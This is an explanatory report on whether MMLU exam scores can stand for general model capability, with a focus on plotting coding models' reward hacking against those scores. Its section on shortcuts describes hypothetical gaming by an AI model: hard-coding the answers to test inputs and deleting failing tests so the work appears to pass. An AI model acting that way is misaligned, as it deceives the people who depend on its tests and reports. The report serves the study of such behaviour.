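# MMLU scores as a proxy for general model capability, and what they can show about reward hacking

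## What MMLU is and what it is used to compare

MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam for language models. It has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and each question has four possible answers, one of them correct. A model's score is the percentage of questions it gets right. Because the exam covers so many subjects and produces a single score, people who work with language models often use that score as a proxy for a model's general capability.

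Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), when older tests were becoming too easy for the best models. About a year after GLUE, a collection of language tasks, was published in 2018, the best models outscored people on it. Much the same happened with SuperGLUE, its harder successor. These tests measured linguistic skill, and others measured everyday common sense. But developers were training their models on all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and many websites, which included a lot of specialised material that hardly any test covered. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure how much of that material a model could use.

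Graduate and undergraduate students gathered the questions by hand from free online sources. Some are practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination or the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Others come from undergraduate courses or from material for readers of Oxford University Press books. Several subjects appear at more than one level, such as high school psychology, which resembles an Advanced Placement exam, and professional psychology, which draws on practice questions for psychologists' licensing exam. The scored part of MMLU has 14,079 questions, with at least 100 in every subject. Researchers use the rest as worked examples or to choose their settings.

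### How the scoring works

One question, which Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* uses as its illustration, asks how glucose gets into a muscle cell. In slightly different words, the choices are:

- A: through carrier proteins known as GLUT4
- B: only when insulin is present
- C: through hexokinase
- D: through monocarboxylic acid transporters

The answer is A. Careful reading does not help much here, since a model either learned the fact in training or has to guess. Other questions require a little reasoning. One from high school mathematics asks how many numbers are in the list from 25 to 100, and the options include both 75 and 76. Blind guessing earns 25% on average, so the baseline is 25% rather than zero.

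There are two common ways to decide which answer a model has given, and both use the probabilities it computes. Given a text, a language model computes how likely each word or word fragment it knows is to come next. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote a prompt that names the subject, gives up to five sample questions with their answers, adds the new question and ends with "Answer:". They then took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D had the highest probability as the model's choice.

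The alternative is to have the model generate an answer and check which letter it gives. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), part of a public evaluation project, scores models this way.

The two methods can disagree. Suppose the correct answer is A, and a model gives A a probability of 0.30, each of the other letters less, and some irrelevant word 0.35. The model gets the point if the scorer compares only the letters, but not if the model has to write its answer, because it would write the irrelevant word. The sample questions in the prompt make this rarer by showing the model what an answer looks like. Hugging Face points out that anyone can read the probabilities of an open model, but companies that sell access to a closed one do not always reveal them. Details like these can change a score by several points or more, and some of the questions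 are faulty, so two published MMLU scores are not automatically comparable.

### From GPT-3 to the present

The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, scored 43.9%. It had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The three smaller versions that Hendrycks and colleagues tested had between 2.7 and 13 billion parameters, and all scored within about a point of 25%, the score expected from guessing. Although much smaller than the largest GPT-3, the 11-billion-parameter model UnifiedQA reached 48.9%, after its makers had trained it further on question-answering data. GPT-3's scores also varied widely by subject, with 69% in US foreign policy and 26% in college chemistry.

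For comparison, people without special training, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, scored 34.5%. The 89.8% figure for human experts is an estimate. Hendrycks and colleagues used the 95th-percentile score on the real exams behind the questions where they had that data (about 87% for the medical licensing exam) and made educated guesses where they did not. The estimate describes a strong candidate in each field, and no single person could come near it in all 57.

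Models closed the distance quickly. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reported 60% for DeepMind's model Gopher, already above the 57.1% that a forecast in the same table gave for June 2022. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, puts GPT-4 at 86% on its release in March 2023, 42 points above the level of two and a half years earlier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of June 2024, scored two points higher, at 88%.

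Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, says that frontier models now meet or exceed the human level on MMLU. If the human level means the expert estimate from 2020, the best models score about 90% or somewhat more. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated, because the top models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark hardly separates them. MMLU-Pro, a harder version from 2024 with ten options per question, is also becoming saturated. In early 2026 the fifteen best models on it all scored at least 87%, and the leader scored 91.2%. MMLU is still widely cited, partly because so many older models have a score on it.

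### Three jobs for one number

The most obvious use of the score is to rank models. DeepMind used it to show that Gopher outperformed GPT-3. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, made MMLU one of the four evaluations on its Open LLM Leaderboard, where developers could compare their models with others.

Economists and trend-watchers instead use the score to hold capability fixed while they measure something else, such as price or model size. Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2025* tracked the price of using a model that does at least as well on MMLU as GPT-3.5, which scored 64.8%. The price per million tokens, the word fragments in which companies meter usage, fell from $20 in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, a drop of more than 280-fold. The smallest model to score above 60% had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024.

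These comparisons hold MMLU scores fixed, so they hold capability fixed only as far as MMLU measures it. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4 Turbo score 86% and 87% on MMLU, but 33% and 50% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Someone who matched the two models by MMLU score would have treated them as roughly equal. The price trend also depends on the benchmark and the level of performance. Epoch AI found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year across the combinations it studied.

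The third use of MMLU, and the most important one here, is to see whether some other behaviour grows or shrinks as models become more capable. A researcher measures the behaviour, such as how often models give false answers, in a set of models and plots it against their MMLU scores. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) did this for programs that write software, and reported that models with higher MMLU scores show less of what they call reward hacking. They describe MMLU as a "coarse proxy" for general capability.

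A capability proxy is a measurable score that researchers use in place of general capability, which nobody can observe directly. A leaderboard based on a proxy is useful if it ranks models in roughly the right order, but a plot with the proxy on an axis also depends on the distances between models. Readers will also usually assume that an axis labeled "capability" shows capability itself, even though the researcher measured exam results.

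### Capability, propensity and shortcuts

Capability is what a model can do when it tries, and propensity is how often it does something when it has the opportunity and the ability. An employer can learn from an accountant's exam results how well she knows tax law, but not whether she pads her expense claims. To find that out, the employer has to check claims she made when she had the chance to pad them and knew how. If she didn't know how the expenses system worked, a clean record would be little evidence of her honesty.

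MMLU scores are exam results, even on the questions about morality, which ask a model to judge whether everyday conduct is right or wrong. A model that scores high on these questions can predict what most people would condemn, but how it behaves when it could misbehave without being caught has to be measured separately.

Reward hacking means raising a measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program receives a numerical reward for its results and adjusts itself to get more of it. Suppose a programmer asks a coding model for a function that sorts lists, and supplies ten lists with the correct results as a test. The model could write a function that recognises those ten lists and prints stored answers, which would pass the test but be unable to sort any other list.

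Specification gaming means satisfying the literal description of a task while missing its intent. For example, a model asked for a test report with no failures could satisfy the request by deleting the tests that fail. In principle, reward hacking involves a score and specification gaming involves an instruction, but a test suite has elements of both, and many authors use the terms interchangeably. "Shortcut behaviour" covers both and means scoring well by a route that the person who set the task did not intend. A shortcut is misaligned when it goes against what that person wanted, so a clever, unforeseen method that achieves what they wanted is not a problem.

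There is a theoretical reason to expect such behaviour from any system that optimises hard against a test. Zhao and colleagues build on 2022 work by Skalse and others, which describes reward hacking as gaining on a proxy reward, which the designer can measure, while losing on the true objective, which the designer cares about. Skalse and others proved that almost no proxy is immune to this. The equivalent in economics is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it their target.

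Goodhart's law applies to both axes of the plot. A coding model's test results are a proxy for working software, and its MMLU score is a proxy for general capability. Developers know that buyers and journalists look at MMLU scores, and a model can gain points without becoming more capable in general, for example if its training data included the questions.

### Reading a relation between two measures

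Once every model has an MMLU score and a shortcut rate, Spearman's rank correlation coefficient can measure how closely the two go together, on a scale from -1 to +1. Suppose five models are ranked by MMLU score, highest first, and then by how often they take shortcuts, most often first. The coefficient is +1 if the two rankings are identical, meaning the most capable models take shortcuts most often, and -1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other, meaning the most capable models take them least often. A value near 0 means that a model's place in one ranking is no guide to its place in the other.

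The coefficient uses only the order of the models, so a one-point lead on MMLU counts as much as a thirty-point lead if no other model scores in between. This is useful when it is unclear how much a point means. But when the models are bunched near the top, small errors in their scores can reorder them and change the coefficient.

Even a strong correlation between two quantities doesn't show that one causes the other. Schoolchildren with bigger feet read better, for example, because they tend to be older and have had more years of lessons. Age is a confounder here, a third factor that affects both quantities and so can create or hide a correlation between them.

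Many differences between language models could play that role, the most obvious being the developer's training method. Suppose one company trains large models and also spends months removing shortcuts, while another does neither. The first company's models will have higher MMLU scores and cheat less, even if capability itself has no effect on cheating. A training method might also raise a model's scores while teaching it to exploit tests, in which case the plot would hide any reduction in cheating that came from the added capability.

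The question is whether more capable models take fewer misaligned shortcuts, and whether a plot with MMLU scores on the x-axis can show this. Waiting for better models is a remedy only if greater capability solves the problem. Otherwise it is a risk, because people will give those models longer jobs and check less of the work.

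## Deciding whether one exam score can stand for general capability

MMLU is a convenient measure of capability because it is broad and a program can mark it, so nobody has to grade essays or set up a computer for the model to operate. Researchers can often look up the scores they need. The journal version of Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), a study of how models' test results correlate, used results for 3,862 models downloaded from Hugging Face's website in March 2024. Giving each of those models several hours of work on a software project would have cost far more.

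MMLU is also separate from the tasks researchers use to measure shortcuts. If they measured capability by the pass rate on the same coding tests that reveal the shortcuts, a model that passed by printing stored answers would earn a higher capability score because it cheated. The two measures would then be related because of how they were defined. A model's MMLU score can be wrong for other reasons, but cheating on a coding task doesn't raise it.

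These advantages are useful only if models that do well on the exam also do well at other things, and mostly they do. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test also tend to do well on others, and he explained this with a single general factor. Several groups of researchers have now applied his method to language models.

### How a table of scores becomes one factor

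Suppose six models get the invented scores below on three benchmarks. A, B and C are older than D, E and F.

| Model | Exam | Coding | Maths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| C | 30 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| D | 90 | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| E | 80 | 90 | 70 | 80 |
| F | 70 | 80 | 90 | 80 |

A researcher who wants one number per model can use principal component analysis (PCA). She first puts the benchmarks on a common scale by subtracting each benchmark's mean, which is 60 here, and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of spread, which is about 22. Model A's 50 on the exam becomes -0.46. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the three rescaled scores that varies most from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights alone would make the sum vary more. Every pair of benchmarks in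 the table has a correlation of 0.79, so the best weights are equal, at 0.58 each, and the component ranks the models in the same order as their average scores.

Each rescaled benchmark has a variance (the square of its standard deviation) of 1, so the total variance is 3. The first component has a variance of 2.57, or 86% of the total. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and the third is the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first two. In this table, the second and third components each account for 7% of the total variance.

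Factor analysis starts from an assumption about where the scores come from. It treats each rescaled score as the sum of two parts:

score = loading × general factor + specific part

The general factor is one unobserved number per model, and a benchmark's loading is how strongly its scores depend on that number. The specific part is whatever affects that benchmark alone, such as trouble with the wording of its instructions. If the specific parts are unrelated, two benchmarks correlate only through the factor, and their correlation equals the product of their loadings. All three correlations in the table are 0.79, so each loading is the square root of 0.79, or 0.89. The factor then accounts for 79% of the variance in each benchmark, and the specific part accounts for the other 21%.

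Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, write the same relation for any number of benchmarks and factors as R = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ. R is the grid of correlations between benchmarks, Λ holds the loadings, and Ψ holds the specific variances. Ψ is zero off the diagonal because each specific variance belongs to only one benchmark.

So the same six models yield 86% by one method and 79% by the other. PCA makes no allowance for specific parts, so some of that variation ends up in the components (Kearns, 2025, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*). Some studies report a third figure, the share of common variance, which leaves out the specific parts and compares the factors only with one another, so it is always 100% when there is only one factor. Different percentages from two studies may therefore describe quite similar data.

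With more benchmarks, the researcher also has to decide how many factors to keep. In parallel analysis, she generates many random tables the same size as her table of scores and keeps only the factors larger than those in the random tables. Kaiser's rule keeps any component with more variance than a single benchmark, and it often keeps more factors than parallel analysis does. The choice of rule can affect the result as much as the data do. Maimon and colleagues tested 60 models on 44 tasks, including MMLU. They kept eight factors, using Kaiser's rule and requiring that the factors cover 85% of the variance.

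### What the studies found

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. The models dated from 2020 to early 2023 and had between 0.4 and 530 billion parameters. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and three factors fitted the scores best: reasoning, comprehension, and language modelling (predicting the next word of ordinary text). Together the three factors accounted for 82% of the variance, and the largest accounted for 33%.

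MMLU loaded on two of the three factors, with 0.64 on reasoning and 0.45 on comprehension. Its loading on the third, language modelling, was slightly negative. This fits the exam, where some questions require a fact and others a calculation. Two models can therefore reach the same score with different mixtures of reasoning and comprehension.

The three factors that Burnell and colleagues found do not rule out a general factor. Their method allowed the factors to correlate, and the correlations were between 0.22 and 0.51. Correlated factors can have a common cause, so a general factor may have been divided among the three. The study's 29 models are also too few to settle how many factors there are. Burnell and colleagues advised caution because the statistical fit was poor, although a second method grouped the tasks similarly.

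Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample, comparing 591 models on 12 tests after removing near-copies from their download. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests in people. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, more than the 40 to 50% it usually accounts for in people. One factor did not fit the data well, so they added a smaller one for knowledge and reading.

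Nine of the 12 tests behind Ilić and Gignac's general factor consist of MMLU questions, sorted by subject. Much of the factor therefore reflects how scores on MMLU subjects correlate with one another, which a sceptic about the proxy would not dispute. The other three tests are more informative. Ilić and Gignac combined MMLU's knowledge subjects into three groups, and scores on these groups correlate at 0.90 or 0.91 with scores on Winogrande, in which a model has to work out what an ambiguous sentence refers to. The correlations are between 0.83 and 0.86 for HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and between 0.71 and 0.75 for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems without answer options. MMLU scores therefore did predict results on other tests, but all three are short text tasks, and the prediction was weakest for GSM8K, where a model has to work out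 an answer and write it down.

Later studies with newer models also found a general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis retained one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 configurations, each a model at a particular setting of reasoning effort, on 12 benchmarks, four of which represent paid professional work or work with tools. Parallel analysis again retained one factor.

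Epoch AI computed the rank correlation for every pair among 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. The method notes on the same page give the last two figures the other way round. Some pairs had as few as five models in common, so the individual correlations are uncertain. Epoch AI uses the overall agreement to justify its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score.

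All this is good evidence that broad benchmarks rank a large and varied set of models similarly, but it is less direct evidence about MMLU today. The two studies that report how MMLU itself relates to other tests, by Burnell and colleagues and by Ilić and Gignac, used models no newer than March 2024, when the exam could better distinguish between models.

### Why the correlations are so high

In the invented table, exam and coding scores have a correlation of 0.79 across all six models. Among the three newer models alone, it is -0.5, because the model that is best at the exam is worst at coding. The same is true of the three older ones. All of the positive correlation comes from the gap between the two generations. Real data are less extreme, since models of the same age also differ in overall strength, but including both very weak and very strong models in a sample still raises the correlation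 to some degree.

Epoch AI warns that including models of very different ability raises the correlations it reports between benchmarks. Its data on time horizon, a measure by the research organisation METR of how long a task a model can complete, run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any benchmark would rank those two the same way. Fiction.liveBench, another benchmark in the collection, covers only models released since December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the rankings of those models to differ more between benchmarks.

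Kearns measured how much of the agreement comes from differences in model size. He compared 4,395 open models, ranging from fewer than one billion to more than 140 billion parameters, on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. He then predicted each model's score on each task from its number of parameters and subtracted the prediction, which left how much better or worse the model did than its size would suggest. The average correlation between these remainders was 0.48.

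The drop in correlation from 0.64 to 0.48 is substantial, because it reduces the share of variance that one ranking accounts for in the other from about 41% to about 23%. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in studies like those of Burnell and of Ilić and Gignac is largely a stand-in for model size. In his own data, the dominant factor accounted for 72% of the common variance. When he included size directly in his statistical model and allowed scores to level off near their maximum, two factors of similar weight replaced it, accounting for 41% and 36%.

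This kind of adjustment is usually impossible for the newest commercial models because their developers do not publish parameter counts. Zhu used release date instead. Date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor (R² = 0.505). After Zhu removed the part of each score that date predicts, the factor's share of the common variance fell by 14.9 percentage points, from 74.5%. The drop was just short of the 15 points that Zhu had set in advance as the threshold for a large effect.

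Newer and larger models really are more capable, as Zhu also points out, so both adjustments remove real differences in capability, not just noise. Researchers can therefore rely on the high correlations when they compare models from 2020 with models from 2026, but not when they compare models released within a few months of one another, because such a sample lacks most of the differences that produced those correlations. The correlation that remains after adjustment is still positive in Kearns's data, which suggests that general capability involves more than size. But it is much too weak for a small lead on one benchmark to imply a lead on another.

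### One underlying ability, or companies that work on everything

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two possible explanations, "deep" and "contingent", for why models that are good at one thing are good at others. In the deep case, there is a single underlying ability, and a developer who improves it improves the model at everything. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate and each has to be improved separately, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case.

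Epoch AI applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the scores behind its Capabilities Index. The first component had positive weights on all the benchmarks listed for it and explained about half of the variance. The second was barely larger than chance would produce. It had positive weights on tests in which a model operates a computer, does simulated office work or plays the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weights on tests of vision and on the hardest tier of a research mathematics benchmark. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5. A colleague of the post's author therefore described the component as "Claude", and the author named it Claudiness.

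A low value means that, for its overall level, a model does relatively better at vision and mathematics than at operating software, not that the model is weak. Epoch AI reads the pattern as modest evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic concentrated on coding and similar work, and its models became very good at that without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics.

The evidence is thin, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, so Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on the most similar models, which may make the scores look more orderly than they are. It also left out benchmarks from before 2023, including MMLU, so the analysis cannot show where MMLU would fall on the second component. MMLU is probably not at the Claude end because it doesn't involve tools or software, but that is a guess from its contents.

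The choice between the two explanations matters a good deal for interpreting a plot of shortcuts against MMLU scores. If the contingent explanation is right, a high score partly reflects a developer's having the money and staff to work on many things at once, including removing shortcuts. Those resources would then confound the relationship between scores and shortcuts. They would also produce the general factor, which looks like the best argument for the proxy.

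### What a multiple-choice exam leaves out

A model taking MMLU doesn't look anything up or edit any files, and a wrong answer has no effect on the next question. An engineer repairing a program, by contrast, reads the code, forms an idea of what is wrong, edits a file and runs the tests. If the repair has broken something else, she may have to start again with what she has learned.

Long tasks can also magnify differences that look small on an exam. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish 13% of such jobs, and one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time will finish 61%. On a test of single steps, the two would be 1.5 points apart. A single mistake is less likely to ruin a real job, because a model can often notice and correct it, but MMLU doesn't test that ability either.

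METR's time horizon measures this kind of work directly. It is the length of tasks that a model can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It can also separate models that MMLU cannot. The smaller versions of GPT-3 scored no better than guessing on MMLU, which is 25%, and GPT-2 XL would probably have scored the same because it is smaller still, with about 1.5 billion parameters. For strong models, time horizon has the advantage of no upper limit, since tasks can always be longer, whereas MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%.

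Hugging Face came to a similar view of its own leaderboard, which by then used the harder MMLU-Pro instead of MMLU, along with five other benchmarks. It stopped accepting models in March 2025 because, as Kearns reports, models were improving at reasoning and tool use, which the six benchmarks did not assess.

Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on MMLU, has since proposed a much wider measure. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as matching the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult. It takes ten domains from a theory of human intelligence based on a century of factor analysis, and gives each domain up to 10 points. The paper scores OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) on this scale.

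| Domain (maximum 10) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total more than doubled, but only one of the 30 added points came from general knowledge, the domain closest to most of MMLU. GPT-4 already had full marks for science, social science and history, and the missing points were for culture. It also scored 86% on MMLU, so no later model can lead it by more than 14 points, and the best lead by four points or somewhat more. Someone who knew only the MMLU scores would conclude that little had changed since 2023. In the wider profile, though, GPT-5 gained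 seven points over GPT-4 in reasoning about new problems, six in mathematics, and ten in vision, hearing and speech, which a text exam cannot test.

The exam does not test learning during a task, and the models lack that ability. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Developers work around this by letting a model process very long texts at once, such as all the files of a program, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to fail on tasks that build up days or weeks of material. They also warn that a total score can hide such a gap. A model that scored 90 points overall but zero for memory storage would still be badly limited, so they recommend publishing the score for every ability.

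The total of 57 depends on choices that other researchers could have made differently. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that, although the underlying theory is well established, whoever applies it chooses the domain weights, the conditions for the memory tests and the way the points are added up. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that equal weights are one option among many. The objection weakens any claim that GPT-5 is 57% of the way to human intelligence. It hardly affects the contrast with MMLU, because under almost any weights most of the gain would be outside general knowledge. A bigger limitation here is that the profile also consists mainly of short tests, and does not show how a model behaves when it works alone for hours.

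An exam can predict an ability it doesn't test. A reading test doesn't measure height, but among schoolchildren its scores would predict height quite well. Zhu studied this problem across 96 configurations and got a mixed answer. The four benchmarks for professional work and tool use did not form a factor of their own, and they correlated with the academic benchmarks almost as strongly as with one another. The models that did well on academic tests were therefore mostly the ones that did well at practical work.

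Zhu then hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, once with a single general factor and once with three. For the four practical benchmarks, using three factors lowered the average squared error by 0.037, on a scale where the scores have a variance of about 1, so the single factor left out a fairly small amount of real information. Three factors did better with the linear methods that predicted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees. Each prediction also used the remaining practical benchmarks, so someone who has only an MMLU score has much less information to predict from.

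Haznitrama and colleagues found a bigger gap when they used tests less like the usual benchmarks. They gave ten models three tests from neuropsychology: picture puzzles, a search for hidden tokens, and a card game in which the rule changes without notice. The models' combined results had a correlation of 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, but the picture puzzles alone had a correlation of just 0.09. Ten models are very few, and that figure could easily change with ten others. Still, it shows how a strong general factor can coexist with an ability that it hardly predicts.

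### When the score is good enough

MMLU can roughly rank models that differ widely in capability. GPT-3 and GPT-4 are 42 points apart, and no plausible choice of benchmark would reverse their order. With many models spread over that range, a researcher can sort them into weak, middling and strong groups and see whether some behaviour becomes rarer from one group to the next. A few misplaced models would weaken a pattern but not create one. The researcher would still have to rule out confounders such as release date and developer, which a better capability measure would not remove.

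An MMLU score is not a good enough proxy for general capability when the models belong to the same generation and are only a few points apart. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are two points apart, could easily rank the other way round on another test, and even if their order is right, the gap doesn't show how much more capable one is at the work in question. The problem is worse if the models come from companies with different priorities, because one may have focused on coding and another on mathematics. It is also worse if the reward hacking occurs in long coding tasks, which require an ability the exam doesn't test.

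A study of the shortcuts models take in software tasks can therefore use MMLU to test whether models from 2026 take fewer than models from 2022. To test whether the more capable of today's leading models take fewer, it needs a different measure that can rank those models by capability.

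## Getting MMLU scores that can be compared between models

Suppose an analyst finds MMLU scores of 88% for one model and 91% for another. The second model may have more knowledge, but the scores may also come from different exams or different test code, or more of the questions may have been in the second model's training data. She can check for each of these three problems, and it makes sense to start with the easiest check, which is to find out where the scores came from.

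### Which exam, and who ran it

Several exams have almost the same name as MMLU. MMLU-Pro is a harder version, MMMLU is the multilingual version, and MMMU is a separate exam with questions about images. If the 88% is an MMLU-Pro score and the 91% is an MMLU score, the 88% model is probably the stronger one.

A recent model may have no published MMLU score. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected the results that developers published in technical reports for 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only 21 of those models had a score for MMLU, while 47 had one for MMLU-Pro, 17 for MMMLU and 74 for the science benchmark GPQA Diamond. Developers choose which results to publish and could leave out a poor MMLU score, so the 21 models are not a random sample.

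An analyst can find missing scores on websites that collect them, but these sites mix results from different testers. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) used scores from one such site, LLM Stats, to compare 288 models for banking work. LLM Stats combines developers' own reports with results from outside evaluators and community leaderboards, so two numbers in its MMLU column may come from tests with different prompts and scoring rules. An analyst who knows where each score came from can at least look up those rules. This is impossible for the MMLU values plotted in SpecBench, because Zhao and colleagues give no source for them.

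Confusing two versions of the exam can easily throw a comparison off by five points or more. In the data that Zhu and colleagues collected, the average score, weighted towards stronger models, was about 88% on MMLU and 83% on MMLU-Pro. The two averages cover different models, so the difference for any one model could be larger or smaller.

### Test settings

In a 2023 account of its leaderboard, Hugging Face described a model whose MMLU score changed depending on the test code used. The code determines the wording of the prompt, the number of sample questions and how the scorer reads the answer. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) reports that even an extra space between question and answer can change the result.

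Alzahrani and colleagues describe two scoring methods besides comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D. In cloze scoring, the model is given the question with one answer at a time. The scorer computes the probability of each answer's text, adjusts for its length and takes the most probable answer as the model's choice. For the question about glucose, it would compare "through carrier proteins known as GLUT4" with "through hexokinase" without showing the model both, so the model could not use one option to rule out another. Hybrid scoring, which they recommend, shows the model all four options but compares the probabilities of the answer texts instead of the letters.

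"When Benchmarks are Targets" (Alzahrani et al., 2024) tested 11 open models from 2023 and found that small changes to how questions are presented or scored could move a model by up to eight places in the ranking. One experiment shuffled the order of the answers in three subjects (college chemistry, college mathematics and global facts), after a manual check that no option referred to another, as "both A and B" does. Yi-6b, a model with 6 billion parameters, lost 8.3 points and fell from third place to ninth. Llama2-13b-chat gained 6.0 points and rose from ninth to fifth.

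Changes this large are unlikely on the full exam. The three subjects have only 300 questions in total, and after the shuffle no model got more than 45% right. The models must have guessed on many questions, and a new order gives every guess a new chance of being right. The two strongest models also kept their ranks.

Luck cannot be the whole explanation, though. Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues also shuffled the answers in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (2024), and every model they tested lost accuracy, some more than others. If only luck were involved, some models should have gained. One possible reason is that the models had seen the questions with the answers in their original order during training. Alzahrani and colleagues suspected something similar of Yi-6b but could not check because its developer had not published the training data.

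For models that reason at length before answering, an analyst should also check whether the test lets them finish reasoning. A scorer that reads the letter probabilities straight after "Answer:" gives them no chance to reason, and a tight length limit may cut them off before they reach an answer. Something like this may have happened in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026), which tested six models on 100 MMLU questions. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 29.2%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, while the other five scored between 53% and 83%. The paper attributes the result to an unusual kind of memorisation, but a fault in the test is a simpler explanation. An analyst who sees a strong model score close to 25% should look at its raw answers first.

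An analyst can make MMLU scores comparable by running every model through the same code, with the same prompt and reasoning setting, and then repeating the test with the answer choices shuffled. If one model beats another with the choices in one order but loses in a different order, the analyst cannot say which is better at the exam.

### Faulty questions and the meaning of 90%

Even with identical settings, scores are unreliable if the answer key is wrong. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 5,700 questions, 100 from each of the 57 subjects. For each question, the experts decided whether the wording and the options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether it was the one in the key. They also looked up the original source where they could. Gema and colleagues named the labelled set MMLU-Redux and used it to estimate that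 6.49% of MMLU's questions are faulty. Virology is the worst subject, with faults in 57 of the 100 questions checked.

| Fault | Share of the whole exam | Virology questions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% | 14 |
| Unclear options | 0.44% | 2 |
| No correct option | 0.62% | 4 |
| More than one correct option | 1.54% | 4 |
| Wrong answer in the key | 1.42% | 33 |
| **Total** | **6.49%** | **57** |

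Some of the faults are easy to recognise. One econometrics question refers to "equation 16", which the question doesn't include. In formal logic, the answer key marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as wrong, although they mean the same thing. Many other faults arose when questions were copied from textbooks and websites, and part of a question became option A while the real option D was lost.

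Faulty questions in virology have little effect on the overall score because the subject has only 166 of the 14,042 questions in the copy of the test that these researchers used. (Hendrycks and colleagues gave the total as 14,079.) Professional law has a larger effect because it has 1,534 questions. The experts found faults in 18 of the 100 they checked, which suggests that the subject has about 276 faulty questions, or 30% of all the faulty questions in MMLU.

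These figures give a rough estimate of what a candidate who knew everything on the exam would score. She would lose 1.4 points to wrong keys, about 0.5 points guessing what the key says where no option is right, and another 0.8 where two options are right and she picks the one not in the key half the time. She would score 97.3% if she understood what every unclear question was meant to ask, and 94.4% if she got all the unclear ones wrong. A model that scores 90% is therefore between four and seven points below the practical maximum. Its score on the sound questions alone could be anywhere from 89%, if it matched the key on every faulty question, to 96%, if it matched the key on none.

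The faults affect all models, so they distort the gap between two models less than they distort each score. If two models each match the key on half of the roughly 910 faulty questions by luck, those questions will usually separate their overall scores by no more than 0.3 points. But a model that has memorised the key would also earn the points that the all-knowing candidate lost, so it could lead an equally knowledgeable model by nearly three points, almost the whole gap between 88% and 91%.

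Gema and colleagues argue that the faults also change the ranking of models. In Virology, Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th on all the questions and first on those without faults. This change is less dramatic than it seems, because the 16th place comes from a long public leaderboard and the first place from a comparison of only ten models, four of which tied for first. All ten got between 37 and 40 of the 43 faultless questions right.

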